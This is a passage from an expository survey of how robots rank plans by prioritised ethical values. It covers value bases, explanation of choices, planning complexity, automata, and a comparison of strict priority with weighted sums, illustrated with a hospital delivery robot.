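|---|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Never annoyed | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Reaches the destination | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Reaches it without delay | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

Far from the theatre, the two plans are equally dangerous. At degree 3, the next level is annoyance, so the robot asks. At degree 2, the next level contains the goals, and the robot sounds the horn because both plans reach the destination but only the horn avoids delay. Grandi and colleagues suggest degree 2 for an urgent delivery to an operation in progress. Near the theatre, sounding the horn is dangerous, so the robot asks at either degree, no matter how urgent the delivery is.

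| Degree of morality | Order, most important first | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | danger, annoyance, goals | ask (annoyance decides) | ask (danger decides) |
| 2 | danger, goals, annoyance | horn (goals decide) | ask (danger decides) |
| 1 | goals, danger, annoyance | horn (goals decide) | horn (goals decide) |

At degree 1 the robot would sound its horn beside an operation to save time. Grandi and colleagues therefore recommend restricting this robot to degrees 2 and 3. The restriction matters because somebody has to set the degree for each delivery, and people in a hurry have a reason to set it low.

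The degree of morality moves all the goals together, which can be too crude. Suppose the person in the corridor is wearing headphones, so asking only wastes time. At degree 3 the robot now stands still with the blood, since any plan that gets past this person annoys them, and politeness ranks above the whole delivery. At degree 2 it would deliver the blood, but it would also sound its horn at people who would gladly have moved if asked. A sensible robot would use the horn only if asking failed. The designer can get this behaviour by splitting the goals and ranking danger first, then reaching the destination, then annoyance, then delay, an order that no degree of morality produces from the original value base. If asking works, both plans reach the destination, and the robot asks because that causes less annoyance. If asking doesn't work, the robot uses the horn because only that plan gets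 the blood delivered.

"Morality" is also an odd name for what changes between the two deliveries, since a robot that annoys a visitor to bring blood to a patient in surgery is hardly less moral than one that politely waits. In their shorter paper, Grandi and colleagues refer to the morality level of "an agent or goal". "Goal" suits the hospital example better, because the deliveries differ in urgency. A designer could also add "a patient in surgery gets blood in time" to the values, and then the robot would not need a different setting for emergencies.

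### Explaining a choice by the deciding level

Suppose a nurse wants to know why the robot asked a visitor to move when it could have used the horn. The robot can go down its levels to the first one where the two plans differ and report that both plans were safe, but the horn would have annoyed somebody. It can leave out everything below that level, including that the horn was faster, because nothing there could have changed the outcome. A robot with twenty levels of values could give an equally short answer.

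To compare two plans, the robot only has to construct two histories and check its formulas on each. Grandi and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, because it is fast even though finding the best plan can be very slow. They promise only a comparison with a particular alternative, and note that even people find it difficult to explain briefly why a plan is better than every other plan.

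Their statement that some value or set of values always decides between two plans also needs qualifying. If the plans tie on every level, no level decides. If they are incomparable by inclusion, the robot can only report where the comparison stopped, for example that Adam's claim to the toy was on one side and Beth's on the other. Counting values instead produces a winner in more cases, but preferring three values to two requires a reason to count all five equally.

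The deciding level also doesn't justify the order of the levels. If the nurse asks why politeness ranks above punctuality, whoever built the value base has to answer. And if the robot sounds its horn in the same corridor the next day, during an urgent delivery, she needs to know that the degree of morality has changed.

Once the deciding value is known, someone may want to know what in the history violated it. This is easy to see for "never annoyed" but can be hard for a formula with several nested operators. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation for a formula's truth or falsity on a given history. A sufficient reason is a set of facts, each present or absent at a particular moment, that guarantees the outcome however the rest of the history changes. A minimal intervention is a set of facts that one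 could change to get the opposite outcome. Both sets are minimal in the sense that no part of the set would be enough by itself.

In one example, a delivery agent must eventually serve every request and must charge at the moment after its battery runs low. At the last moment of its history, it has an unserved request and a low battery. The low battery alone is a sufficient reason for the violation. The agent has no next moment in which to charge, so no other change to the history would help.

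In the hospital example, the method gives two sufficient reasons why "horn, move" violates "never annoyed": the annoyance at moment 1 and the annoyance at moment 2. The only minimal intervention removes both. For "ask, move", which violates "reach the destination without delay", one minimal intervention removes the delay at the end. Another puts the robot at its destination at moment 0, before it has asked anyone. Both would make the formula true, but the second is useless to the nurse. Fionda and colleagues consider every history of the same length, including those that no action could produce, so a robot would have to check the suggested changes against its action theory before offering them as explanations.

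### Other rankings of plans

Planners could combine temporal formulas with strict priority long before the hospital robot. *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2006) introduced a language for a user's preferences about how a plan unfolds. In its example, Claire is tired and hungry, and she lists her dinner preferences from best to worst, giving each alternative a number from 0 (fully satisfied) to 1 (not satisfied). For food, she gives 0 to pizza, 0.4 to spaghetti and 0.5 to crêpes. For waiting time, she gives 0 to a takeaway, 0.2 to cooking with ingredients she already has, 0.7 to a restaurant and 0.9 to cooking after a trip to the shop. On each list, a plan receives the number of the first alternative it satisfies.

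The language has several operators for combining such lists, and they can rank the same plans differently. For example, pizza at a restaurant scores 0 for food and 0.7 for waiting, while home-cooked spaghetti scores 0.4 and 0.2, with lower scores being better. The operator "lex" compares the lists in order of priority, so Claire goes to the restaurant if food comes first and stays at home if waiting comes first. Adding the scores favours staying at home, by 0.6 to 0.7. Judging each plan by its worse score also favours staying at home, by 0.4 to 0.7.

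Bienvenu and colleagues' language can compare any two plans, which they regard as an improvement on earlier languages that left many plans incomparable. Grandi and colleagues object because they want to allow incomparability in dilemmas. The disagreement probably comes from the applications, since someone choosing dinner wants an answer and a wrong one does little harm.

Grandi and colleagues also object that the earlier language cannot express a value base efficiently. They don't elaborate, but one difficulty is that the grammar allows "Lex" to combine Claire's lists but not sums of lists. A designer who wants to count satisfied values on each level therefore has to write a list such as "all ten values, or else at least nine, or else at least eight". The obvious way to write out "at least five out of ten" is as a choice between 252 combinations of five values.

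On the other hand, Claire's lists contain steps between full satisfaction and none, which a single formula in a value base lacks. Strict priority makes limited use of these steps because "lex" uses only the order of the numbers on each list, so a difference of 0.1 has the same effect as a difference of 1. Going by her numbers, Claire likes spaghetti and crêpes about equally. But if food has priority, "lex" ranks spaghetti that requires a trip to the shop (0.4 for food, 0.9 for waiting) above crêpes from a takeaway (0.5 and 0).

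*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent programmed to control an unmanned aircraft. Its ordinary plans follow the rules of the air, and the programmers assume they are ethical. If these plans run out or fail, the agent gets new ones from an external planner, each with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent compares the plans' most serious violations first, and if those tie, it compares the number of violations at each level of seriousness.

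In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. An airport staff member has strayed onto the area to the right. The concerns, from least to most serious, are damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with airport equipment (2), collision with people (3) and collision with a manned aircraft (4).

| Route | Concerns it might violate | Gravest |
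|---|---|---|
| Left, over the runway lights | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Right, towards the staff member | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Straight on, towards the manned aircraft | 4 | 4 |

The agent turns left. A plain count of violations would send it straight on, since that route violates only one concern.

These rankings depend on the phase of flight, unlike the hospital robot's values. Dennis and colleagues point out that moving ten metres to the left might harm people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The engineers therefore specify what violates "do not harm people" separately for each phase, such as take-off or landing. The resulting policies are easy to inspect, but the agent depends on its engineers to anticipate the relevant contexts and outcomes.

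The agent considers only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016) describes a later system by the same team. According to Grandi and colleagues, this system ranks values in a way equivalent to their own counting criterion, but its ethical rules link particular actions, or failures to act, to violations in a given context. The system can therefore track repeated violations. For the hospital robot, "horn, horn, move" would contain two violations of politeness and "horn, move" only one.

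In exchange, the 2016 system can handle only values whose violation it can attribute to a single action. "Close a door after opening it" does not qualify, because the robot may close the door at any later time, so no single action violates the rule. A designer who wants to handle such values and also count repeated violations can stay with LTLf and add formulas such as "sound the horn at most once" and "at most twice" to the same level as "never annoyed". Each additional blast then violates one more formula, until all of them have been violated.

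All these methods turn a ranking of values into a ranking of plans. Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, doubt that there is a single correct way to do this. They propose that the agent construct arguments for and against each plan and let the arguments defeat one another. Their example is a robot that fetches medicine from a pharmacy and ranks its own safety above its good condition, and both above a neighbour's privacy. It can take a short cut through the neighbour's garden, cross the road away from the crossing, or take a safer route that leads through water.

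If the robot had a value base of things to avoid, it would take the short cut, because that route violates only the least important value. Luo and colleagues require an argument for a plan to name a value that the plan promotes. The short cut promotes none, so no argument supports it, and the winning argument is that the wet route promotes safety. A designer could also get the wet route from a value base by writing safety as something the robot must do, such as using the crossing at some point, instead of as a danger to avoid.

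## Finding the best plan and what it costs

A value base lets a robot tell which of two plans is better, but the robot still has to find good plans among a vast number of bad ones. The hospital robot has only three actions, yet these can form about 3.5 billion twenty-step plans. Grandi and colleagues prove that comparing two plans takes little time, but that three other tasks are extremely hard in the worst case: detecting a moral conflict, testing whether a contraction is minimal by inclusion, and testing whether a plan is non-dominated, meaning that no other available plan beats it.

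### Comparing two plans

The robot can compute the two histories quickly, applying its action theory once per action, and then has to evaluate its formulas. An efficient way to evaluate a formula is to fill in a table with a row for each part of the formula and a column for each moment. The robot works from the smallest parts up to the whole formula, and from the last moment back to the first. This table evaluates "arrive without delay" on the history of "ask, move":

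| Part of the formula | Moment 0 | Moment 1 | Moment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| destination | no | no | yes |
| delayed | no | yes | yes |
| $\neg$delayed | yes | no | no |
| destination $\wedge$ $\neg$delayed | no | no | no |
| $F(\text{destination}\wedge\neg\text{delayed})$ | no | no | no |

The whole formula is false at moment 0, so the plan violates the value. Each table entry depends only on entries that are already filled in. "Eventually", for example, is true at a moment if the row above it is true at that moment or if "eventually" is true at the next one. Doubling the length of the plan or the formula roughly doubles the size of the table.

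The comparison problem is therefore in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. This result assumes that the robot acts alone, and comparison becomes much harder when the robot doesn't know what other agents will do.

### Why finding a plan is hard

The hardness results come from classical planning. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied a simple form of it in which the goal is a list of facts that must be true or false when the plan ends. He proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete.

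PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because every other problem in PSPACE translates into each of them in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for any one of them would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, which few researchers think possible.

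A plan can be too long to store, so it is not obvious that planning is in PSPACE. With 20 facts there are $2^{20}$ states, just over a million. A plan never needs to visit a state twice, but even the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of the states. Bylander avoids writing the plan down. To find out whether $N$ actions can lead from one state to another, the computer tries every possible halfway state and checks whether $N/2$ actions are enough for each half. It splits the halves in the same way until it reaches single actions. For a million actions this takes about 20 rounds of halving, so the computer holds only about 20 halfway states in memory at once. The method can still be slow, because each round may involve trying a million states.

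Bylander shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating computations with limited memory into planning problems. The facts describe the contents of the memory, each action carries out one step of the computation, and the goal is for the computation to end with "yes". Anyone who could solve all planning problems quickly could therefore answer any question in PSPACE quickly.

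Much of the difficulty comes from actions that undo the effects of other actions, as when a robot can both open and close doors. If actions can only make facts true, each useful action adds at least one fact, so the shortest plan has no more actions than there are facts. Bylander shows that planning is then in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The hospital example is one of these easier problems because none of the robot's actions reverses an earlier effect. Its six facts allow 64 states, but the robot can reach only seven of them from a blocked start.

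### Tracking values with automata

A classical planner checks its goal only in the final state, so a temporal formula must first be translated into a goal about that state. *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals* (Torres and Baier, 2015) describes the usual approach, called compiling the formula away. A program turns the formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the history one moment at a time and changes state as it goes. The history satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in an accepting state. The program then adds facts to the planning problem that record the automaton's state, and the goal becomes "the automaton is in an accepting state".

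The automaton for "never sound the horn" needs two states, "kept" and "broken". It starts in "kept", moves to "broken" at the first blast and stays there. "Sound the horn at most once" needs three states, for no blasts, one blast and more than one.

To track several values at once, the planner combines the robot's state with the states of all the automata into a product. Suppose the hospital robot travels between 50 places, and the way ahead is either blocked or clear, which gives 100 states. Its two values are never to sound the horn and never to sound the horn near the operating theatre. Whether the robot clears the way by asking or by using the horn, it ends up in the same state, so these 100 states don't show whether it has kept its values. Adding the two automata, each with two states, gives $100\times2\times2=400$ combined states. The robot can reach at most 300 of them, because it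 can't break the second value without also breaking the first.

The planner can now search for a route through the combined states, as if they were points on a map. A route that reaches the destination with both automata in "kept" is a plan that satisfies both values. In the version by Grandi and colleagues, the facts "annoyed" and "dangerous" serve the same purpose as the automata, since they stay true once the robot has made them true.

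The trouble is that each additional two-state automaton doubles the number of combined states:

| Values tracked | Combined states |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 10 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 104,857,600 |

Complicated formulas can also have large automata. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, distinguish two kinds. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a history if some series of choices ends in an accepting state. Its size is exponential in the length $n$ of the formula in the worst case. A deterministic automaton always has exactly one next state, and its size can be doubly exponential, growing like $2^{2^n}$. Tumova and colleagues note that automata for temporal formulas are usually much smaller than the worst case.

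Torres and Baier compile formulas in polynomial time using a different kind of automaton. They prove that their translation is correct. In their tests, it was much faster than earlier methods on some classes of formulas but had weaknesses on others. It also adds bookkeeping actions, which can make plans much longer.

### Conflicts, contractions and dominated plans

Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete by translating in both directions between it and classical planning. In one direction, they make the goal of a classical planning problem the robot's only value. The robot then faces a moral conflict exactly when the classical problem has no solution, so detecting conflicts is at least as hard as planning. (The value has to be "eventually, the goal holds", because the goal by itself would refer to moment 0.)

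In the other direction, they join all the values with "and" and use the result as the goal of a classical problem. Their proof leaves out a step, because a classical goal can't contain temporal operators. The polynomial translation by Torres and Baier supplies this step by turning the joint formula into a final-state goal, and the problem remains in PSPACE.

Testing whether a set of values is a minimal contraction takes a series of conflict tests. The robot first checks that some plan satisfies all the values in the set. It then adds each missing value by itself and checks that this produces a conflict. Testing the missing values one at a time is enough, because if the robot could add several together without conflict, it could also add any one of them. In the hospital, the contraction "never dangerous, never annoyed, reaches the destination" lacks only "without delay", so two tests show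 that it is minimal. Testing for a minimal contraction is also as hard as conflict detection, because a full set of values is a minimal contraction of itself exactly when it contains no conflict.

To test whether a plan is non-dominated, the robot must check whether any plan of at most $k$ actions beats it. The result can depend on $k$. The blocked hospital robot can't reach its destination with $k=1$, so standing still is non-dominated, but with $k=2$, "ask, move" beats standing still.

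This problem is hard because, as Bylander also showed, deciding whether some plan of at most $k$ actions reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete. If reaching the goal is the only value, a plan that misses the goal is dominated exactly when some plan within the limit reaches it. To show that the problem is in PSPACE, Grandi and colleagues propose comparing the given plan with every other plan, which they say needs little memory because the computer stores only two plans at a time. This argument works only for short plans, because storing a long plan can take far more memory than writing down the limit $k$. A limit of one million takes only seven digits to write, but the computer may then have to store a plan with a million actions.

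The theorem is still true, because the computer doesn't have to store the rival plan. The lecture course *Planning and Optimization* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) proves the matching result for classical planning with a procedure that guesses one action at a time and stores only the current state and the remaining budget. For a value base, the procedure would also have to store how far each formula has progressed, then compare the values satisfied at the end with those the given plan satisfies. A systematic search can replace the guesses and still use only polynomial memory, by Savitch's theorem.

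### One level at a time

Working through the priority levels in order is a better way to find the best plan than checking plans one by one. The planner satisfies as much of level 1 as possible, fixes that result as a requirement, and then moves on to level 2.

Camacho and colleagues mention a home robot that should cook dinner, wash the dishes and do the laundry, in that order of importance, before its battery runs out. Suppose the battery lasts three hours, dinner and dishes take two hours each, and laundry takes one. The planner first looks for a plan that includes dinner and finds one. It then looks for a plan with dinner and dishes, but none exists because the two would take four hours. Finally, it looks for a plan with dinner and laundry and finds one. The planner needs only three searches to find the best plan, in which the robot skips the dishes but still does the laundry.

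When a level contains several values and plans are ranked by counting, the planner has to fix how many of those values are satisfied, rather than which ones. For example, the childcare robot Rob ranks plans this way and has one toy. Level 1 contains the two subsistence values. A search for a plan that satisfies both fails, but a search for one that satisfies at least one value succeeds, perhaps by giving the toy to Beth. If the planner then fixed "Beth has a toy", it could no longer satisfy the value on level 4, that whoever asked first gets a toy, because Adam asked first. It has to fix "at least one child has a toy" so that the lower levels can still decide between the children.

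A robot that ranks by inclusion can use a simpler method, going through the values on a level one by one and keeping each value that is compatible with those it has already kept. The resulting plan is non-dominated, but where plans are incomparable, the order of the values decides between them, which the designer may not have intended. If Beth's subsistence is tried first, for example, Beth gets the toy.

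Under either criterion, the method needs at most as many searches as there are formulas, but each search can take exponential time in the worst case. With yes-or-no values, the method always finds a best plan if every search runs to completion. It is less reliable for levels with graded costs.

### Actions with several possible effects

So far, every action has had a predictable effect. If a door may or may not open when the robot pushes it, the robot needs a strategy that picks each action based on what has already happened, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. This makes planning harder even for ordinary final-state goals. Helmert and Röger list the problem as complete for exponential time if the robot can observe everything, and for doubly exponential time if it can observe only part of its surroundings.

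De Giacomo and colleagues show how a robot can pursue their tiers of increasingly demanding objectives in such a setting. At any moment, an objective is enforceable if the robot can achieve it whatever happens, pending if it can achieve it only with luck, and otherwise unsatisfiable. A robot following an adaptive strategy always secures the most demanding objective that is currently enforceable. Among the ways of doing so, it chooses one that keeps the highest possible further tier pending, and if luck makes that tier enforceable, it secures that tier too.

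Their example is a cleaning robot that starts in Office A of a circular building. Its goals have three tiers: clean Office D, clean Lab II as well, and clean Lab II before Office D. The robot can reach Office D through the other offices or through the labs, but the labs are behind gates that the building manager may close at any time. The adaptive strategy is to go through the offices, clean Office D, and then clean Lab II if the gates are still open. Going through the labs first might achieve the top tier, but the robot could get locked in and never reach Office D. A strategy designed only for the easiest goal might stop after Office D even if the gates are still open.

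De Giacomo and colleagues compute the strategy by treating the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. They build a deterministic automaton for each objective and combine it with the robot's possible states. They then solve the game to find where the robot can force success and where it needs the environment to cooperate. For each pair of objectives, they also find where the robot can force the easier one while keeping the harder one possible. Three tiers therefore require solutions for three single objectives and three pairs. While acting, the robot chooses each action by looking up its current position in these results.

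The paper proves that an adaptive strategy always exists. In the worst case, computing it takes time doubly exponential in the size of the objectives and exponential in the size of the domain, but the number of games grows only with the square of the number of tiers. According to the paper, the doubly exponential growth comes from building the automata and rarely occurs in practice, but the paper contains no experiments.

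The method can avoid a product of all the automata because the tiers are nested, but it is hard to turn the values in a value base into nested tiers. Suppose the home robot's tiers are "dinner", "dinner and dishes" and "dinner, dishes and laundry". If the robot can't do the dishes, doing the laundry makes no difference to the ranking, whereas in a value base it still does. A designer can restore the full order with a tier of the form "this outcome or a better one" for every possible outcome except the worst. With one value per level, this takes 7 tiers for three values and 1,023 for ten, so the total computation can be large even though each tier adds little.

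The guarantee also doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is. Even if the manager closed the gates once in ten years, the cleaning robot would give up its top tier to rule out getting locked in.

### Stopping before the search is complete

Grandi and colleagues accept that practical robots may often be unable to guarantee a non-dominated plan. They suggest looking for faster algorithms that approximate one, or for restrictions on the language or the actions that make the problem easier. Tumova and colleagues describe planners that are more efficient because they explore only a sample of the product, but note that these often give a weaker guarantee of finding a plan when one exists.

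With a weighted sum, a plan can be called nearly the best if, for example, its total penalty is within 5% of the minimum. Strict priority has no such measure, because a plan that satisfies nineteen values out of twenty may be the worst one available if the value it violates is on level 1. The effect of stopping the search early therefore depends on which level the robot has reached. If it has finished levels 1 and 2, no other plan does better on those levels, and the robot can only have missed improvements on lower ones. If it stops during level 1, it may endanger somebody even though a safe plan existed.

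A designer can prevent the worst of this by giving the robot a safe plan to start with. In the hospital example, standing still is never dangerous, and comparing plans takes little computation. The robot can start by standing still and switch only to plans that rank higher under the value base. Whenever time runs out, its current plan will be safe, though it may not deliver the blood.

An incomplete search also limits what the robot can truthfully report. If it annoyed a visitor, it can say only that it found no plan that satisfied every value, not that a moral conflict left it no choice. A nurse who thinks of a better plan can still propose it, and the robot can quickly check whether it is better.

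## Strict priority compared with weights

Halder and colleagues describe weighting as the most common way to prioritise objectives in motion planning. A weighted sum can compare any two plans, and the planner only has to find the one with the best total, which existing software does well. However, the designer has to find the right weights.

### Adding up values

Juma and colleagues handle weighted preferences by translating the planning problem into partial weighted MaxSAT, where a program decides which of a set of statements are true. The solution must satisfy every hard condition, and the program looks for the one that also satisfies the greatest total weight of soft conditions. The starting state, actions and goal are hard conditions, and the preferences are soft ones. Each translation covers plans of a single length, so the planner tries increasing lengths. The first plan it finds is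 the best of its length, though a longer one might satisfy more preferences.

Suppose a designer gives the hospital robot one safety value with weight 10 and eleven courtesies with weight 1 each, and only two plans are available.

| Plan | Safety (10) | Courtesies (1 each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but rude | satisfied | none | 10 |
| Dangerous but polite | violated | all eleven | 11 |

With these weights, the robot endangers somebody in order to be polite, because eleven courtesies together outweigh safety. The designer may well have thought that safety matters ten times as much as any one courtesy, without considering eleven at once. Grandi and colleagues rejected weights to rule out this kind of result. The designer could instead make safety a hard condition, which no number of courtesies could override. But if every available plan were dangerous, the planner would return no plan.

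*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) assigns numerical utilities to actions as well as facts. In one example, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. The five count as 5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the one person counts as 1 or −1. A plan's utility is the sum over the facts in its final state, so pulling the lever scores 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4. A utilitarian principle, which permits only plans with the best final state, therefore requires the bystander to pull the lever.

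In a second example, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the tram's path. The final states again score 4 and −4, so the utilitarian principle requires pushing him. But Lindner and colleagues also give pushing a utility of −1, and their deontological principle forbids any plan that contains an action with negative utility, however good the outcome. Utilities can thus be added up or used to rule out a plan, and their version of the principle of double effect does both. It forbids intrinsically bad actions and harm as a means to the goal, and then requires the good consequences to outweigh the bad ones.

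In reinforcement learning, the weights go into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many systems add an ethical reward to the task reward, while some only penalise unethical behaviour. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that finds rubbish in its way. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hurt another agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent has one reward for reaching its destination, $R_0$, and another for civility, $R_v$. The designer combines them into one, such as $R_0+wR_v$, and must choose $w$ so that the agent learns to use the bin.

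### When weights can reproduce strict priority

Safety lost to the eleven courtesies only because its weight was too small. A weight of 12 would have been enough, since the courtesies add up to 11. The same idea works for any number of levels if the designer ranks plans by counting. Let level $k$ contain $n_k$ values, each with weight $w_k$. Give the values on the lowest level, $m$, a weight of 1, and work upwards with

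$$w_k = 1+\sum_{j=k+1}^{m} n_j\,w_j .$$

Suppose two plans tie on every level above $k$, and the first satisfies more values on level $k$. The first plan gains at least $w_k$ there. It can lose at most $w_k-1$ on the lower levels, which is the sum of all their weights. The first plan therefore has the higher total, as strict priority requires.

With one safety value, three fairness values and eleven courtesies, the weights are 1 for a courtesy, $1+11=12$ for a fairness value and $1+11+3\times12=48$ for safety. A plan that satisfies only the safety value scores 48, and one that satisfies everything else scores 47. The construction also works if each value has finitely many grades. Eleven courtesies with grades from 0 to 4 can contribute up to 44 points, so a one-grade step in a fairness value has to be worth 45. Halder and colleagues space their weights with powers of two. Juma and colleagues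 similarly give each hard condition a weight greater than that of all the soft conditions combined.

A designer who counts yes-or-no values can therefore get strict priority from software for weighted sums, but the weights depend on one another. If somebody adds two courtesies to the original eleven, the thirteen together outweigh a safety value of 12 by one point, and the software gives no warning. In a value base, the designer can add courtesies without adjusting the safety level.

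The weights also grow quickly. With twenty levels of ten values each, the top weight is $11^{19}$, or about $6\times10^{19}$. Halder and colleagues point out that software for arbitrarily large integers is widely available, so the size is manageable. But ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about sixteen digits, so a single courtesy at the lowest level would be lost to rounding.

A single set of weights can't reproduce a ranking by inclusion, because inclusion can leave two plans incomparable, whereas any two totals can be compared. If Adam's and Beth's claims to the only toy have equal weights, the plans tie and a lower level may decide between them. If the weights differ, one child wins outright. To keep the plans incomparable, a designer would have to consider many sets of weights at once. One plan beats another by inclusion exactly when it has the higher total under every set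 of positive weights in which each value outweighs all the values on lower levels combined.

A similar argument to the spacing one applies to learned behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) relies on an earlier theorem that, if an ethical policy exists, some ethical weight makes every reward-maximising policy ethical. Roughly, the agent can gain only a limited amount of reward by neglecting ethics, so a large enough weight makes the penalty for even the smallest lapse exceed the gain. The theorem does not cover moral conflicts, because in those every policy violates something.

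A sufficient weight can also be hard to guess. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a simulated agent that has to carry out an instruction without pushing people, and should rescue a person in danger. A weight of 0.53 was enough for ethical behaviour when the agent always started from the same state, but guaranteeing it from every state required a weight of 3.56. A designer who tested the robot only from its usual starting state could easily choose a weight that is too low for other starting states.

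*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several moral values. In its example, a self-driving car learns to respect safety, achievement and comfort, and its behaviour depends on how the designer orders them. The rewards are used to get the agent to follow that order.

A fixed penalty for harm can be sufficient only if it is large enough and the rewards weighed against it are bounded. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studies an agent that can either bring water to thirsty people or earn rewards from a task of its own. If the agent's own rewards can grow without bound, they eventually exceed any fixed penalty. The hospital robot has the same problem if it earns a point for each minute saved, with no maximum.

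Balogh instead uses a veto based on each action's acceptability grade, which ranges from 0 to 1. If any actions have a grade of at least ½, the agent may choose only among those; otherwise, it may choose only among the actions with the highest grade. It chooses between the permitted actions according to its own rewards. This amounts to strict priority with two levels, in which all grades of ½ or more count as equal. Unlike a hard condition, it always permits at least one action.

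### Quantities without a smallest step

The spaced weights work only if each level has a smallest possible improvement, and many physical quantities have none. Suppose a robot must leave as much clearance as possible around patients, up to one metre, and punctuality counts only when two plans leave the same clearance. Punctuality is worth 1 point. If the robot measures clearance in centimetres, each centimetre must be worth more than 1 point, so the full metre must be worth more than 100. If it measures in millimetres, the metre must be worth more than 1,000. The weight required for clearance grows without limit as the measurements become finer.

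A cleverer formula than a weighted sum would not help. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function* (1954) that no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order on a continuum. A short proof by contradiction starts by assuming that such a function exists, with higher numbers for better outcomes:

1. For each clearance $x$, being on time is better than being late, so there is a gap between the numbers for "$x$ and late" and "$x$ and on time". Every such gap contains a fraction. Pick one for each $x$.
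2. If $x'$ is a larger clearance than $x$, then "$x'$ and late" is still better than "$x$ and on time". The gap for $x'$ therefore lies entirely above the gap for $x$, so the two fractions differ.
3. Every clearance between 0 and 1 metre now has a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because all fractions can be put in a list (first, second, third and so on), while the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

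The theorem matters less for planners with a fixed list of actions and a limit on plan length, because they have finitely many plans, which a designer could number from worst to best. But the designer would have to rank the plans first, so the numbers would not help to find the best one. A robot that chooses its own speeds and paths has a continuum of options, so a designer who wants a single score must decide how small a difference in clearance still counts.

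Halder and colleagues mention another drawback of weighted sums when values are graded. Suppose a robot can take one of three routes past two wards, and each route gets a score from 0 to 10 for how quiet it keeps each ward.

| Route | East ward | West ward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

With weights $a$ and $b$, route C scores $4(a+b)$. The better of A and B always scores at least $5(a+b)$, so no weights make C the best route. Strict priority doesn't choose C either, because it favours whichever ward ranks first. A designer who thinks C is the fair choice needs a different rule, such as judging each route by the ward that fares worse.

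### Does any value deserve absolute priority?

Even where weights and levels can produce the same rankings, a designer has to decide whether safety should be able to lose to a large enough number of courtesies. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the difference to one axiom of expected utility theory, called continuity. If $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then for some probability $\alpha$ the gamble

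$$\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r$$

is exactly as good as $q$. Let $p$ be a punctual delivery, $q$ a late one and $r$ an injured patient. According to continuity, some risk of injury is small enough to make the gamble on punctuality as good as being late. If avoiding injury has strict priority, any risk at all makes the gamble worse.

The other three axioms are completeness (any two options are comparable), transitivity, and independence (mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion doesn't change which is better). An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms can be described as maximising the expected value of a single number. As Shakerinava and colleagues recount, Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity the agent still maximises expected utility, but the utilities are lists of numbers compared lexicographically. Strict priority can therefore be just as consistent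 as weighting. Ranking by inclusion also gives up completeness.

Because of continuity, spaced weights no longer give safety strict priority when outcomes are uncertain. If safety has a weight of 12 and a courtesy has a weight of 1, a robot that maximises its expected total will accept a 5% risk of violating safety to keep one courtesy, because the risk lowers that total by only 0.6 points and breaking the courtesy would lower it by 1.

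The best-known philosophical defence of strict priority is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It ranks equal basic liberties above the principle that governs social and economic inequalities, so a society may not trade basic liberties for prosperity. Rawls called this a lexical order. He wanted to avoid settling every conflict by intuitions about how much each principle weighs, because people's intuitions differ. A designer who has to choose a weight for safety faces the same difficulty.

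Rawls recognised that strict priority only works for some principles. The first principle has to make limited demands that people can fully meet, or the later ones never come into play. If maximising happiness came first, two policies would rarely tie on it, so the principles below it would hardly ever matter. For the hospital robot, "never dangerous" is a suitable first value because many plans satisfy it completely, whereas putting "leave as much clearance as possible" first would send the robot on long detours to gain another millimetre. Rawls's argument therefore supports strict priority for yes-or-no values that the robot can usually satisfy, but gives little support for ranking graded values this way.

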